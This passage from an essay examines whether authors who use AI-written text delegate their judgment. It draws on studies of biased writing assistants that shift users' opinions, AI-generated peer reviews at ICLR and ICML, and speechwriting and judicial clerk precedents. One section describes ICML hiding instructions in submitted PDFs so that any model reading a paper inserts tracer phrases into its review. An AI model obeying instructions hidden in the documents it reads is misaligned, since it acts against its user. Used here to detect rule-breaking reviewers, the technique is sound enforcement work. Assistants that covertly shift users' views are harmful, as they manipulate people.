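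*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) reports that teachers' most consistent objection at a workshop on assessment was that live questioning takes too long in large classes. AI examiners may remove much of that obstacle, since Sarne and colleagues paid an average of at most $1.37 per examination for the models. But they haven't yet compared their AI examiner's grades with those of human examiners.

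### Signing a text without feeling like its author

People sometimes sign text that they don't feel is theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each person wrote one alone, received one from GPT-3, chose one from several that GPT-3 had written, and edited another. Participants tended to say that the AI-written postcards belonged to the AI, even after editing them. Yet when they uploaded the postcards to a website and filled in the author's name, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI for each type of AI-written postcard.

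In a second experiment, 96 people received AI-written postcards but were told that either an AI or a human ghostwriter named Sasha had written them. They more often said that a postcard belonged to its ghostwriter when they thought the ghostwriter was human, so the mismatch between who they felt owned the card and whose name was on it was larger for Sasha than for the AI. People therefore leave out the names of human ghostwriters as well as AI ones.

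The study shows why a signature is weak evidence that someone regards the content as their own, although signing a postcard involves much less judgment than signing a peer review. A feeling of ownership isn't a good substitute. The chemist may feel that the English prose belongs to the model even though she reached every conclusion in it, and some people later regret sending messages that a chatbot drafted, even though they approved them at the time.

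### Opinions that come from the model

The opposite mismatch is more serious for any test based on questioning. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. The assistant influenced what people wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

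Most participants didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, described how the process feels to a writer: "I'm expressing my own thoughts with some aid." A writer with this impression could honestly say she used AI only to help with the writing.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) confirmed the effect in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the shift occurred across political topics and among people of all leanings. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent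 the shift.

Biased suggestions from a writing assistant changed people's views more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch. A writer who is convinced by a good reason an assistant suggests has weighed it, so a change of opinion isn't always delegated judgment. But if the quality of the reasons were the whole explanation, reading the arguments should have changed views about as much. The researchers think people adopt the view partly because they write it themselves.

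Such a writer could do well under questioning because she now believes what she wrote, remembers the main points and can probably find new reasons for them. Her answers would show that she understands and endorses the position, but not that she would have taken it without the assistant. Asking her where the view came from might not help, since most participants hadn't noticed the assistant's influence.

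Researchers can detect this influence across a group by randomly giving people assistants biased for or against something, such as social media. If people whose assistant favors social media end up viewing it more favorably than people whose assistant opposes it, the assistants have changed some people's opinions. Researchers can't tell from this comparison which people would have held the same view anyway.

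### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a comparison group who wrote without help, and a realistic delay before the questions. A legislator may have to defend a speech a week after drafting it, and by then even one who wrote unaided will have forgotten some of it. In the experiment by Bergh and colleagues, the gap between students with and without ChatGPT in accurately recalling a line of code narrowed from 37 percentage points to 20 over two days, mostly because those without it had forgotten more.

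Authors should have the text in front of them except when asked to quote it, so that researchers don't mistake poor memory for poor judgment. The questions should go beyond what the text answers, or a quick reader could find the answers on the page. The interview should also be unannounced, because an author who expected it could ask a chatbot to predict the questions and explain the argument to her. The researchers would then be testing her preparation.

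Researchers also need to know how well people already understood the subject, because experts can improvise a defense of almost anything in their field. Some authors should have a human helper instead of an AI, because otherwise researchers might blame AI for an effect that any assistant would have. Politicians, for example, have long delivered speeches that other people wrote. Even if the scores were the same, human help would differ in a way that matters for gradual disempowerment, because a person would have thought about the question.

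### A study that could distinguish the two readings

Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people who write position statements at work, such as council staff and employees of charities. Each reads a ten-page briefing on a proposed advocacy office, takes a short test on the subject, and records an initial view with reasons. The researchers then randomly assign 200 people to each of five groups:

- Unaided authors write a 500-word statement alone.
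- Polishers write a statement alone, then have a model improve the wording.
- Free users write with a model in any way they like.
- Authors with human help can ask an assistant for anything, through a similar chat window.
- Readers receive someone else's statement that agrees with their initial view, and only read it.

The free users matter most because the dispute is about what people do with a model when nobody tells them how to use it. The polishers show what happens when people hand over only the wording, and the readers show how much anyone could learn from the text alone.

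The researchers interview half of each group on the same day and the other half a week later. Each person gives only one interview, because answering questions would refresh their memory before a second one. With 100 people per group at each interval, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups.

In the interview, people first try to quote and summarize their statement from memory. They then receive a copy in which the researchers have reversed one premise, as Claude did in the student's essay about self-driving cars, and get a chance to object. After the researchers restore the premise, they ask for reasons that the statement doesn't give. Finally, they change a fact in the briefing and ask what should happen to the argument. Graders score the answers without knowing which group each person was in.

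For each ability, the results can be expressed as

*g* = (*U* − *F*) / (*U* − *R*),

where *U*, *F* and *R* are the average scores of unaided authors, free users and readers. A *g* of 0 means that free users do as well as people who wrote alone, and a *g* of 1 means that they do no better than people who only read a statement. The share of errors that Oertel and colleagues' participants found corresponds to a *g* of 0.39.

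To test for adopted opinions, the researchers would also give half the free users a model that mildly favors the office and the other half a model that mildly opposes it. The human assistants would get similar instructions. Everyone would record their view again after the interview. The delegation and editing readings predict different results.

| Outcome | If free users mainly edit | If free users delegate judgment |
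|---|---|---|
| Quoting | Worse than unaided authors, similar to polishers | Worse than unaided authors |
| Summarizing | *g* near 0 | *g* well above 0, unless they read the statement carefully |
| Noticing the reversed premise | *g* near 0 | *g* closer to 1 |
| Giving reasons beyond the text | *g* near 0 | *g* closer to 1 |
| Revising after a fact changes | *g* near 0 | *g* closer to 1 |
| Final view | Similar with either model | Depends on which way the model leaned |

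Both readings predict that authors will have trouble quoting their own text, so Kosmyna and colleagues' best-known result wouldn't help to decide between them. If authors who had human help did as badly on the measures other than quoting as those who used AI freely, the cause would be handing over the work, whether to a person or to an AI.

The results could also be mixed. Free users might defend their statements as well as unaided authors do, but mostly hold whichever view their model favored. In that case, the interviews alone would suggest that they had made up their own minds.

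## Peer review, where the text is a judgment

A peer review exists to state an expert's judgment of a paper, so a reviewer who lets a model decide what the review says has delegated the whole task. Several reviewers assess the same paper and usually score it, so researchers can compare the verdicts of reviewers who used AI with those of reviewers who didn't. This is much harder with speeches or press releases. ICLR, the AI conference whose reviews Lepp and Smith studied, also publishes its reviews of rejected papers.

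Some conferences distinguish polishing from delegated judgment in their rules. In 2026, ICML, another leading AI conference, let some reviewers use a model to understand papers and polish their reviews. These reviewers could not ask it for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, for key points or an outline, or for the review itself. ICML called such requests "delegation of judgement and critique" in its instructions to reviewers.

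### The 21% figure

In November 2025, Pangram Labs ran its EditLens detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that over half showed some AI involvement. Liang and colleagues had earlier estimated that LLMs modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Use has probably grown since then, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the earlier ones are shares of text and the 21% is a share of reviews.

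As a check, Emi ran EditLens on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated. EditLens therefore rarely mistakes human reviews for AI ones. The check doesn't show whether an AI-written review was based on the reviewer's own criticisms.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) simulated that case by having models reduce old human reviews to notes on their main points, then expand the notes into new reviews about four times as long. Pangram's commercial detector, which is based on EditLens, labeled over 92% of these reviews "AI" rather than "Mixed". The 21% therefore probably includes reviews by people who read the paper, noted their objections and had a model write them up.

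### Scores for the same papers

Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. He concluded that reviewers were outsourcing their verdicts, because the scores should be the same if AI had only reworded their opinions. But that conclusion follows only if the reviewers and papers were otherwise alike at each level of AI involvement. Reviewers who use AI might be more generous or less experienced, or might have received better papers.

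Abdulhai and colleagues controlled for differences between papers by choosing about 9,000 ICLR 2026 submissions that each had one review classed as human and one as AI-generated. They report in their abstract that the AI reviews scored papers a full point higher, but the averages in their results section are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of only 0.3 points.

The smaller figure fits earlier research better. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, used the detector GPTZero to compare reviews of the same ICLR 2024 papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied the mixture method to reviews from 2024 and 2025 and had GPT-4o review some papers by itself.

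| Source | Reviews compared with human reviews | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Russo Latona and colleagues | AI-assisted, ICLR 2024 | +0.14 |
| Sharma and colleagues | AI-assisted, ICLR 2024 and 2025 | +0.24 (human papers), +0.34 (AI-assisted papers) |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Classed as AI-generated, ICLR 2026 | +0.30 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Written by GPT-4o alone, ICLR 2025 | +1.6 (human papers), +2.2 (AI-assisted papers) |

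Even a small difference can affect whether a paper is accepted. Russo Latona and colleagues matched papers by topic and by the scores of their other reviews. A paper with one AI-assisted review was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a similar paper with none, and 4.9 points more likely if it was near the acceptance threshold.

For human papers, the gap for AI-assisted reviews was about 15% of the gap for GPT-4o alone. If every reviewer who used AI either copied a score like GPT-4o's or kept their own, then about 15% of them copied it. But the average would be the same if all of them moved 15% of the way toward the model's score. The gap could also arise without any delegation, because reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't, even when they review the same paper.

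The pattern across papers is similarly ambiguous. Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviewers were most lenient toward weak papers and about as demanding as other reviewers toward strong ones. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, so reviewers who copied some of its scores would produce this pattern. But a reviewer who had only skimmed a paper might also avoid a harsh score, with or without AI.

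Models' scores for newer papers suggest that most reviewers didn't simply copy a model's generous verdict. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that human reviewers gave ICLR 2026 papers an average of 4.3, while three models gave averages of 6.8 to 7.9. If the reviewers whose text Pangram classed as AI-generated had copied such scores, the gap between their scores and other reviewers' would have been over two points instead of 0.3. They may have chosen the score themselves and told the model to justify it.

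Reviewers may also have used a stricter model or prompt. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) finds that Gemini was generally more favorable, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave rejected papers scores closer to those from human reviewers. A reviewer could copy a strict model's score without raising the average, so neither higher nor similar scores prove whether reviewers delegated their verdicts.

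There is better evidence about area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial AI use in 49% of area chairs' reports for ICLR 2025. For papers with similar scores, chairs who used AI were more likely to recommend acceptance than those who didn't. But when GPT-4o was given the reviews of 230 papers, it accepted only 19% of them, while 47% were actually accepted. If chairs had been copying a model like GPT-4o, those who used AI should have been harsher than those who didn't.

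### Criticisms the reviewer may not have chosen

Reviewers who set their own scores can still take their reasons from a model. Abdulhai and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the strengths and weaknesses in each review. Human reviews were 58% more likely than AI reviews to criticize a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to discuss its relevance. AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability.

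Differences between reviewers could explain part of this. Someone who works in a second language may be more likely to use AI and less inclined to criticize another author's English. But working in a second language doesn't explain as easily why a reviewer would care so much more about reproducibility, so models probably supplied some of the criticisms.

Agreement among reviewers also suggests delegated judgment. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews, which found that AI reviewers agreed with one another excessively. If two of a paper's four reviewers rely on models, the paper may receive fewer than four independent opinions.

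Suppose a reviewer finds a paper's main result unconvincing, gives it a 4 and asks a model to write the review. The model adds two objections about reproducibility, which she leaves in without checking. She made the decision herself but delegated part of the argument. The authors may then spend a week running experiments to answer objections that nobody held.

### Why a polishing-only rule is hard to enforce

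Saha and colleagues tested whether detectors could enforce a rule that allows only polishing. They started with 3,499 reviews that people had written between 2013 and 2017, and had models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro polish them for grammar, flow and clarity. The models did not see the papers and were told to preserve the reviews' technical content. The researchers discarded any polished version more than 25% longer than the original.

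They tried three open-source detectors (LogLikelihood, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars) and two commercial ones (Pangram and GPTZero). On the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts, Pangram labeled 3.1% of the honestly polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero labeled 3.4%. If a conference had 75,000 reviews, all polished this way, a 3% error rate would mean 2,250 false accusations. The open-source detectors made fewer such errors in some cases but missed many reviews that AI had written entirely.

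Pangram labeled about three-quarters of the polished reviews "Human", so the human reviews in Abdulhai and colleagues' comparison probably include many polished ones. If so, the 0.3-point gap is mainly between reviews that a model largely wrote and all the others, and it provides little evidence about polishing.

Pangram handled light grammar correction better. Saha and colleagues accepted every Grammarly suggestion on 100 human reviews, and Pangram labeled 89 of the results "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". This is probably because Grammarly corrected individual phrases and left most sentences alone, while the models often rebuilt whole sentences. But even with no "AI" labels in 100 reviews, the true rate of such errors could be up to about 3%, so the test can't show that Grammarly users are safe from false accusations.

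Reviewers who translate their reviews would run more risk of being wrongly accused. When the researchers translated reviews into Chinese and back with two different tools, Pangram labeled 1.1% of them "AI" with one tool first and 4.5% with the other first. A reviewer who thought through her criticisms in Chinese and then translated them could be accused of letting a model judge the paper for her.

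Some reviewers might also break the rule without meaning to. The models more often added technical content when they had the paper, when the prompt didn't tell them to preserve the content, or when it set a generous word limit. In an excerpt from one published example, the human reviewer calls some results good, adds "but I'm not an expert in this area", and asks how the authors trained part of their system. The reviewer asked only for help with the prose, but the excerpt from the polished version includes "Decision: Reject" and a request for more detailed experiments. The full original may also have contained a verdict.

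### Penalties and an experiment at ICML

ICML used a different method to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to use it at all. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), who helped organize the conference, describe it in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. They hid instructions in each paper's PDF for any model reading it to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance.

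The phrases turned up in 795 reviews, about 1.5% of those written under the ban, by 506 people. ICML deleted those reviews. It also rejected 497 papers written or co-written by 398 of these people, who had to review in order to submit their own work. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that reviewers who broke the AI policy could have all their submissions rejected.

These phrases are better evidence of delegation than a detector's score because they show that a model had access to the paper, which it wouldn't need to polish a finished review, and that some of its output reached the review. Checking for them could still flag a reviewer who wrote her own draft and uploaded it with the paper, and would miss one who read a model's verdict and put it in her own words.

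ICML also ran the most informative experiment so far, which Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Among papers whose authors allowed AI assistance, the researchers randomly moved 1,686 to reviewers who had to work without AI. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive rule, although some of their reviewers also worked under the ban. The moved papers had an acceptance rate of 27.0% and an average score of 3.31 on a six-point scale, compared with 26.5% and 3.32 for the others. In a second comparison, the researchers randomly assigned reviewers to one rule or the other. Across 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the scores differed by an average of 0.002 points.

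Permission to polish therefore had little or no effect on verdicts, as the editing reading predicts. This is weaker evidence about delegation, because the experiment randomized the rules rather than what reviewers did. In a sample of reviews, Pangram classed 59% as human-written for papers moved to the ban and 37% for the others, so the rules changed AI involvement in only about one review in five. ICLR's 0.3-point gap would be about 0.15 points on ICML's shorter scale. If AI involvement had that effect, the two groups' average scores would have differed by about 0.03, which is within the experiment's margin of error. An effect of half a point would have produced a difference of 0.11, which the experiment would almost certainly have detected.

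In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted at least one forbidden use. The true rates could be higher, since ICML excluded the people it had caught and others may not have wanted to confess. But a forbidden request isn't always delegated judgment, since the reviewer may check the answer against the paper. A permitted use can also be delegated judgment, for example if a reviewer relies on a model's summary and never notices that it misstates the main result.

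No experiment has yet separated reviewers who only polished their text with a model from those who delegated their judgment to it. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any use of a model, which could help if they were candid, and holds them responsible for its output. Conferences could also produce openly labeled AI reviews, which area chairs could compare with the human ones. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 machine learning researchers who were split on whether conferences should do this. In an earlier trial at ICLR 2025, a model commented on the reviews instead of the papers, and 27% of the reviewers who received its feedback revised their reviews.

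### Press releases and job postings

There is real evidence that peer reviewers delegate judgment to AI, but it is stronger for the criticisms in a review than for the verdict. Over a third of the surveyed reviewers under ICML's permissive rule admitted asking AI for help that the conference counts as delegating judgment, and AI-written reviews raise different issues from human ones. But the scores in AI-written reviews are close to those human reviewers give, and reviewers who gained permission to use AI for polishing judged papers much as before.

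Other kinds of text may involve less delegation than peer reviews. Someone has to give the model the facts behind a press release, such as the hiring of a new finance director, just as with a consumer complaint. A company also chooses to issue a press release, puts its name on it and may lose money if a claim is wrong, whereas many reviewers review because they have to, and the authors never learn their names. AI researchers may be unusually willing to use these tools, so even reviewers in other fields could behave differently.

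An employer has usually decided what a job is and what it pays before anyone asks a chatbot to write the posting. The chatbot might still add a requirement for five years' experience, and a busy manager might leave it in. That would be delegated judgment, and it would affect everyone who decided not to apply because of it. It would be harder to detect than in peer review, because a posting has no score and nobody else has independently written one for the same job.

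## Ghostwriting and speechwriting as precedents

Politicians, judges and executives have put their names to other people's words for centuries. Alexander Hamilton drafted George Washington's Farewell Address, and The American Prospect's *ghost stories* recounts how Hamilton's widow went to court to get the draft that proved it. Americans still read the address as Washington's advice. If ghostwriting is the precedent, a legislator who reads out an AI-written speech is doing nothing new, and the origin of the words is no evidence that he gave up his judgment.

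The precedents support only part of this argument. Many people who used ghostwriters clearly decided what to say, but others signed or read out texts whose content they had never considered. The history is most useful for showing how these two groups differed.

### From briefing to delivery

Pro Rhetoric's *Everyone is afraid of ghosts*, an article for speechwriters, describes the usual process. The speaker tells the writer what he wants to say, the writer produces a draft, and the speaker edits it, perhaps several times. In a government, other officials may also have to approve the text. The speaker then delivers the speech and takes responsibility for it. In *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024), a speechwriter for a Swedish prime minister says that "hours and hours of dialogue" had made the prime minister's views clear,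 and that the prime minister objected whenever a draft got them wrong.

The sociologist Erving Goffman separated three roles that one person often plays at once. The author chooses the words, the animator speaks them, and the principal is the person whose position they express. *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric*, a study of the profession, describes speechwriters as authors but neither animators nor principals. Bill Oliver was certainly the animator of his speech in New Brunswick, and the dispute is about whether he was also its principal.

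Any step can fail. Knapp and Hulbert's *Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity* (2017) describes Warren Harding stopping mid-speech during the 1920 presidential campaign to tell the crowd that he had never seen the text before and didn't believe what he had just said. It also describes the head of a $50 billion company who read out a speech on business ethics without having seen it beforehand, because her speechwriter had finished late. She then held a lively discussion with the audience, so she may well have been able to defend what she had read. Speakers also aren't always held responsible for what they read. *Plagiarism*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, recalls a Canadian speechwriter who lost his job over a plagiarized speech that did no damage to the career of the prime minister who delivered it.

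Abraham Lincoln's first inaugural address is a good example of correction. William Seward, his secretary of state, suggested an ending in which "mystic chords" would harmonize again when "breathed upon by the guardian angel of the nation". Lincoln kept the chords but had "the better angels of our nature" touch them. This improved the rhythm, but it also changed the point by moving the hope of peace from a heavenly protector to the character of his listeners.

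A speechwriters' phrase in George W. Bush's January 2002 State of the Union address affected policy. By David Frum's account, chief speechwriter Michael Gerson asked him to sum up the case against Iraq. Frum wrote "axis of hatred", which Gerson changed to "axis of evil", and the final speech applied the phrase to Iran and North Korea as well. Ryan Crocker, an American diplomat who had been working with Iranian officials on Afghanistan, later blamed the speech for wrecking that cooperation. Bush approved the line and evidently meant it, so he hadn't left his foreign policy to a speechwriter, but a person can approve a striking phrase without considering everything it will commit him to.

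### Bormann's objection and the replies

Ernest Bormann, an American communication scholar, argued in 1961 that ghostwritten speeches are deceitful. Audiences judge a leader partly by how well she thinks and speaks, and a speech written by someone else gives them false evidence of what Bormann called "honest, independent ability and achievement".

Defenders reply that leaders are too busy to write, that hiring a writer is like hiring an accountant, and that audiences know about speechwriters. Most of the 20 speechwriters in Świątczak-Wasilewska's survey rejected Bormann's argument, and one who wrote for a British prime minister called it "ridiculous". An American business speechwriter compared using a speechwriter to having a surgeon take out your gall bladder instead of doing it yourself.

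The comparison with surgery is a poor defense against the charge of delegated judgment. A patient relies on the surgeon's judgment as well as the surgeon's hands, so an executive who treats her speeches the same way has let someone else decide what to say. Public knowledge of speechwriters is no better as a defense, because everyone in a chamber could know that a chatbot wrote a member's speech even if the member had never thought about its content.

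A more relevant reply is that the speaker and writer work out the speech together. Some of the surveyed speechwriters accepted that an ethical problem arises when this doesn't happen, or when lobbyists write the speech. The survey shows how speechwriters think the job should work, but it is weaker evidence of how it usually works. The respondents, whom Świątczak-Wasilewska found through professional conferences, have reason to defend their trade, and several wrote for prime ministers or governments.

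Deborah Brandt, a literacy scholar, examined ghostwriting in terms of the value people attach to writing. According to a student's summary, *Brandt's "Who's the President?"* (2012), her 2007 article begins with the politician Dennis Kucinich, who objected to rival candidates' ghostwritten campaign books and asked, "If a president has a ghostwriter, who's the president?" *Brandt and Ghostwriting* (2012), another student's summary, explains that writing both confers status and marks it, so a leader who signs a ghostwritten book gets credit for an ability she may not have shown.

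Brandt's later work also suggests that hired writers add more than wording. Brandt (2014) studied people who write for much of their working day and observed that government writers "infuse government documents with aspects of their own subjectivities" (quoted in *Book Review*, in the journal Present Tense). A council's report can therefore contain emphases that its named author never chose, even if a person wrote every sentence.

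### Judges who decide and clerks who explain

Law clerks, usually recent graduates, often draft American judges' opinions. Dane (2020), in *Law Clerks*, asks why this makes lawyers uneasy when hardly anyone minds that presidents have speechwriters or that legislative staff draft statutes. One answer is that legislators exercise political will, and the text of a law puts their choice into effect. A judge is supposed to reason, and the opinion is that reasoning, so a clerk who writes it may be reasoning for the judge.

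Dane considers this distinction too simple, because legislators also reason and judges sometimes write opinions to justify what they have already decided. The distinction still helps explain why AI drafting matters more in a peer review than in a press release. In a review, as in a judicial opinion, the reasons are much of what the institution asked for.

Todd Peppers, a historian of the clerkship whom Dane quotes, points out that a justice may choose who wins while a clerk chooses whether the opinion rests on a narrow ruling on jurisdiction or a complex new legal test. Later courts have to follow that reasoning, so the clerk's choice can affect people outside the case. Chief Justice William Rehnquist said that justices must control "the explanation of the outcome" as well as the outcome. He also said that his clerks wrote the first draft in almost all cases and that some drafts changed little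 before publication.

Milton Shadur, a federal trial judge in Illinois, was one of the few judges who thanked clerks by name for their drafts. He added that he reworked every draft word by word and read every authority it cited. Dane, who clerked for Justice William Brennan, recalls that the clerks usually drafted Brennan's opinions and that Brennan made few changes, although he made it clear that he was in charge. Brennan might have changed little because his clerks already knew what he thought, so the amount of editing doesn't reliably show how much of the thinking was the judge's own, and the same is true for a chatbot user.

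In *Ghostwriters on the court?*, Wahlbeck, Spriggs and Sigelman (2002) looked for clerks' influence on the prose of the first drafts that two Supreme Court justices circulated in the 1985 term. Lewis Powell worked on each opinion with several clerks, while Thurgood Marshall reportedly left most of the writing to his. The researchers detected individual clerks' styles in both justices' drafts, but more clearly in Marshall's.

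For Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), *Judicial Ghostwriting*, the question was whether justices had come to rely on clerks more over time. They counted 63 common words, such as "the", "also" and "her", whose frequency depends little on the subject. A justice who writes alone should use these words more consistently than one whose clerks change every year. For each word in each opinion, they compared the actual count, *c*, with the expected count, *e*, based on all of that justice's opinions. If "also" makes up 0.2% of a justice's words, for example, a 4,000-word opinion should contain it 8 times. If it appears 16 times, it adds (16 − 8)²/8 = 8 to the total. For a justice with *K* opinions, the variability score is

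*V* = [Σ(*c* − *e*)²/*e*] / [63(*K* − 1)].

The sum includes a further category for all other words. *V* should be about 1 if the frequencies vary only by chance.

Justices' scores ranged from 1.78 for Oliver Wendell Holmes, who gave his clerks mostly minor tasks, to 3.85 for Sandra Day O'Connor. The whole Court's score rose from 2.66 in 1910–1921 to 3.59 in 2005–2009. Rosenthal and Yoon conclude that justices increasingly rely on clerks to write. As support, they cite the markedly lower scores of Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two modern appeals judges known for writing their own opinions.

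The score is much less reliable for individual justices, as the table shows.

| Justice | Reputation | *V* |
|---|---|---|
| William Rehnquist | Clerks wrote almost all first drafts | 3.01 |
| Antonin Scalia | Drafted his own opinions | 3.08 |
| John Paul Stevens | Drafted his own opinions | 3.30 |
| Thurgood Marshall | Left most drafting to clerks | 3.33 |
| Harry Blackmun | Gave clerks unusual control | 3.70 |

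Longer opinions may also explain part of the rise in *V*. If a writer's habits differ even slightly from one opinion to the next, *V* − 1 grows roughly in proportion to length, because a longer text makes the same difference easier to detect. The average opinion grew from 2,051 words in the earlier period to 4,261 in the later one. On this simple model, the extra length alone would have raised *V* from 2.66 to about 4.4, which is more than the actual increase. Historical accounts agree that clerks took on more drafting, but *V* is a poor measure of how much more.

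Both studies also share a limitation with AI detectors. If a justice dictated every step of an argument and a clerk wrote it up, the opinion would still look delegated.

### Medical articles that arrive already written

Dane notes that serious critics consider ghostwriting dangerous in medical research, even though the result matters more there than the prose. The ghostwriter often works for a company that sells the treatment, so the company can influence how an apparently independent researcher presents the evidence.

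In 2010, the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, alleged that two prominent psychiatrists had put their names to a 2003 editorial they hadn't written. According to *Academic ghostwriting*, another Language Log post, the group's evidence was a set of emails involving a marketing firm, Scientific Therapeutics Information. One of the psychiatrists denied the accusation.

In a better-documented case, a writer at the same firm drafted a journal article for the manufacturer of the antidepressant paroxetine, reporting the results of a trial in adolescents. A psychiatry journal published it in 2001 under the names of 22 authors. The article described paroxetine as effective and generally well tolerated. Independent researchers reanalyzed the trial in 2015 and found that the drug had worked no better than a placebo and had increased harms, including suicidal thoughts and behavior.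 The manufacturer had also sponsored the trial, so the ghostwriter wasn't the only source of the error. But the 22 names gave doctors the impression that many experts had weighed the evidence and reached this conclusion.

Like speechwriting, medical ghostwriting involves a brief, a draft, corrections and approval, but the two differ in who gives the brief. A prime minister tells her speechwriter what she wants to say, while a drug company may tell a ghostwriter what it wants a professor to say.

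### When borrowed words express the author's judgment

These cases suggest four conditions under which someone can use another writer's words and still be making the judgment.

| Condition | A case that met it | A case that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The author has a view of her own, or forms one while checking the draft | Lincoln changed the point of Seward's ending | A researcher signs a company's article without studying the data |
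| The author reads the draft with enough time and knowledge to reject it | Shadur read every authority his clerks cited | Harding first saw his speech when he delivered it |
| The writer serves the author and not a hidden third party | The Swedish speechwriter worked to the prime minister's brief | The manufacturer's writer drafted the paroxetine article |
| The author answers for the content | Shadur took sole responsibility for any errors | The Canadian speechwriter took the blame for the prime minister's speech |

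The judgment is the author's if she has her own view and a real chance to reject the draft. A loyal writer and the prospect of blame make her more likely to use that chance and less likely to be misled by the draft. Feeling that the text is hers doesn't make the judgment hers, since people can feel that way about a text they haven't weighed.

None of the conditions requires the writer to be human. The imaginary legislator who asked a chatbot for four objections, struck out two and checked another against the bill met them about as well as Lincoln did. The precedents therefore show that AI-written prose alone doesn't prove delegated judgment. Whether people who use AI usually meet the conditions depends on how a model differs from a speechwriter.

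### How far a model resembles a speechwriter

A speechwriter's time is expensive, so leaders tend to save it for important occasions. A model makes drafting almost free, but the named author can't read any faster. Suppose an MP uses a model to answer 500 emails a week, with 150 words in each reply. At 240 words a minute, the MP would need more than five hours just to read the replies, before checking any of them. If a human assistant wrote them, the MP might read no more of them, but the assistant would at least have thought about each email.

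Speechwriters disagree about how much AI has changed. David Murray, whom Świątczak-Wasilewska quotes, argues that leaders still need human writers because "good writing demands good thinking". In The Spectator's *AI is killing the art of speechwriting* (2025), a speechwriter complains of lost income but says the problem began before AI, when executives stopped caring how well their speeches were written and asked for a few words to go with their slides. Both writers have a financial interest in the question. Even so, if The Spectator's account is right, some AI-written speeches are replacing human-written ones that the speaker never thought about either, so the change removes the speechwriter's judgment but not the speaker's.

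Models also write for many people at once. A Supreme Court clerk typically works for one justice for one year, so one clerk's habits affect few judicial opinions. But clerks come from a handful of elite law schools, which may be enough to make justices sound alike. Dartmouth (2015) announced a study that found clerks had made the Court's style more consistent and individual justices' styles less consistent. The finding concerns style, not legal reasoning. Still, if a few dozen clerks in separate offices can have this effect, a few models that write for millions of people could have a much larger one. The experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that the effect could extend to people's views.

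A model may also have little information about what its user thinks, but human speechwriters can be badly informed too. Ted Sorensen was both a close adviser and a speechwriter to John F. Kennedy. Since Lyndon Johnson's presidency, however, White House speechwriters have often had weak links to the president and known too little about policy, according to research that Świątczak-Wasilewska cites. A user who gives a model her notes, her past speeches and the bill might give it better information than those speechwriters had. But a speechwriter who doesn't know where the boss stands on advocacy offices will probably ask, whereas a model can produce a complete speech from one line of instructions.

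Nobody can hold a model to account the way an employer can hold a speechwriter to account. A speechwriter can refuse to write a false claim, and can lose a job or a reputation over writing one. One of the surveyed business speechwriters would quit before writing a speech meant to harm people, and others would turn down tobacco companies. Models also refuse some requests, but their developers set those limits for all users at once. Having no aide to fire could even be an advantage if it left the blame with the politician who gave the speech, but he might equally blame the software.

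In other ways a model could serve a legislator better than a person could. It has no memoir to sell and no reputation to build. *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric* repeats a story that Frum lost his job for claiming credit for "axis of evil", and describes a public quarrel between two other Bush speechwriters over who had contributed what. In Pro Rhetoric's *From "Oratorical Inflation" … to Rhetorical Recession?*, a Washington speechwriter complains about a politician who used to drop the script after a line or two, and says he prefers a speaker who will "read it like a man". A legislator who discards a model's best paragraph won't face that complaint. The model will also usually do as she asks, though she still has to check its work, as the grammar edit that reversed a student's premise shows. But the company that trained the model has commercial interests, which a user can't easily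 see in a draft.

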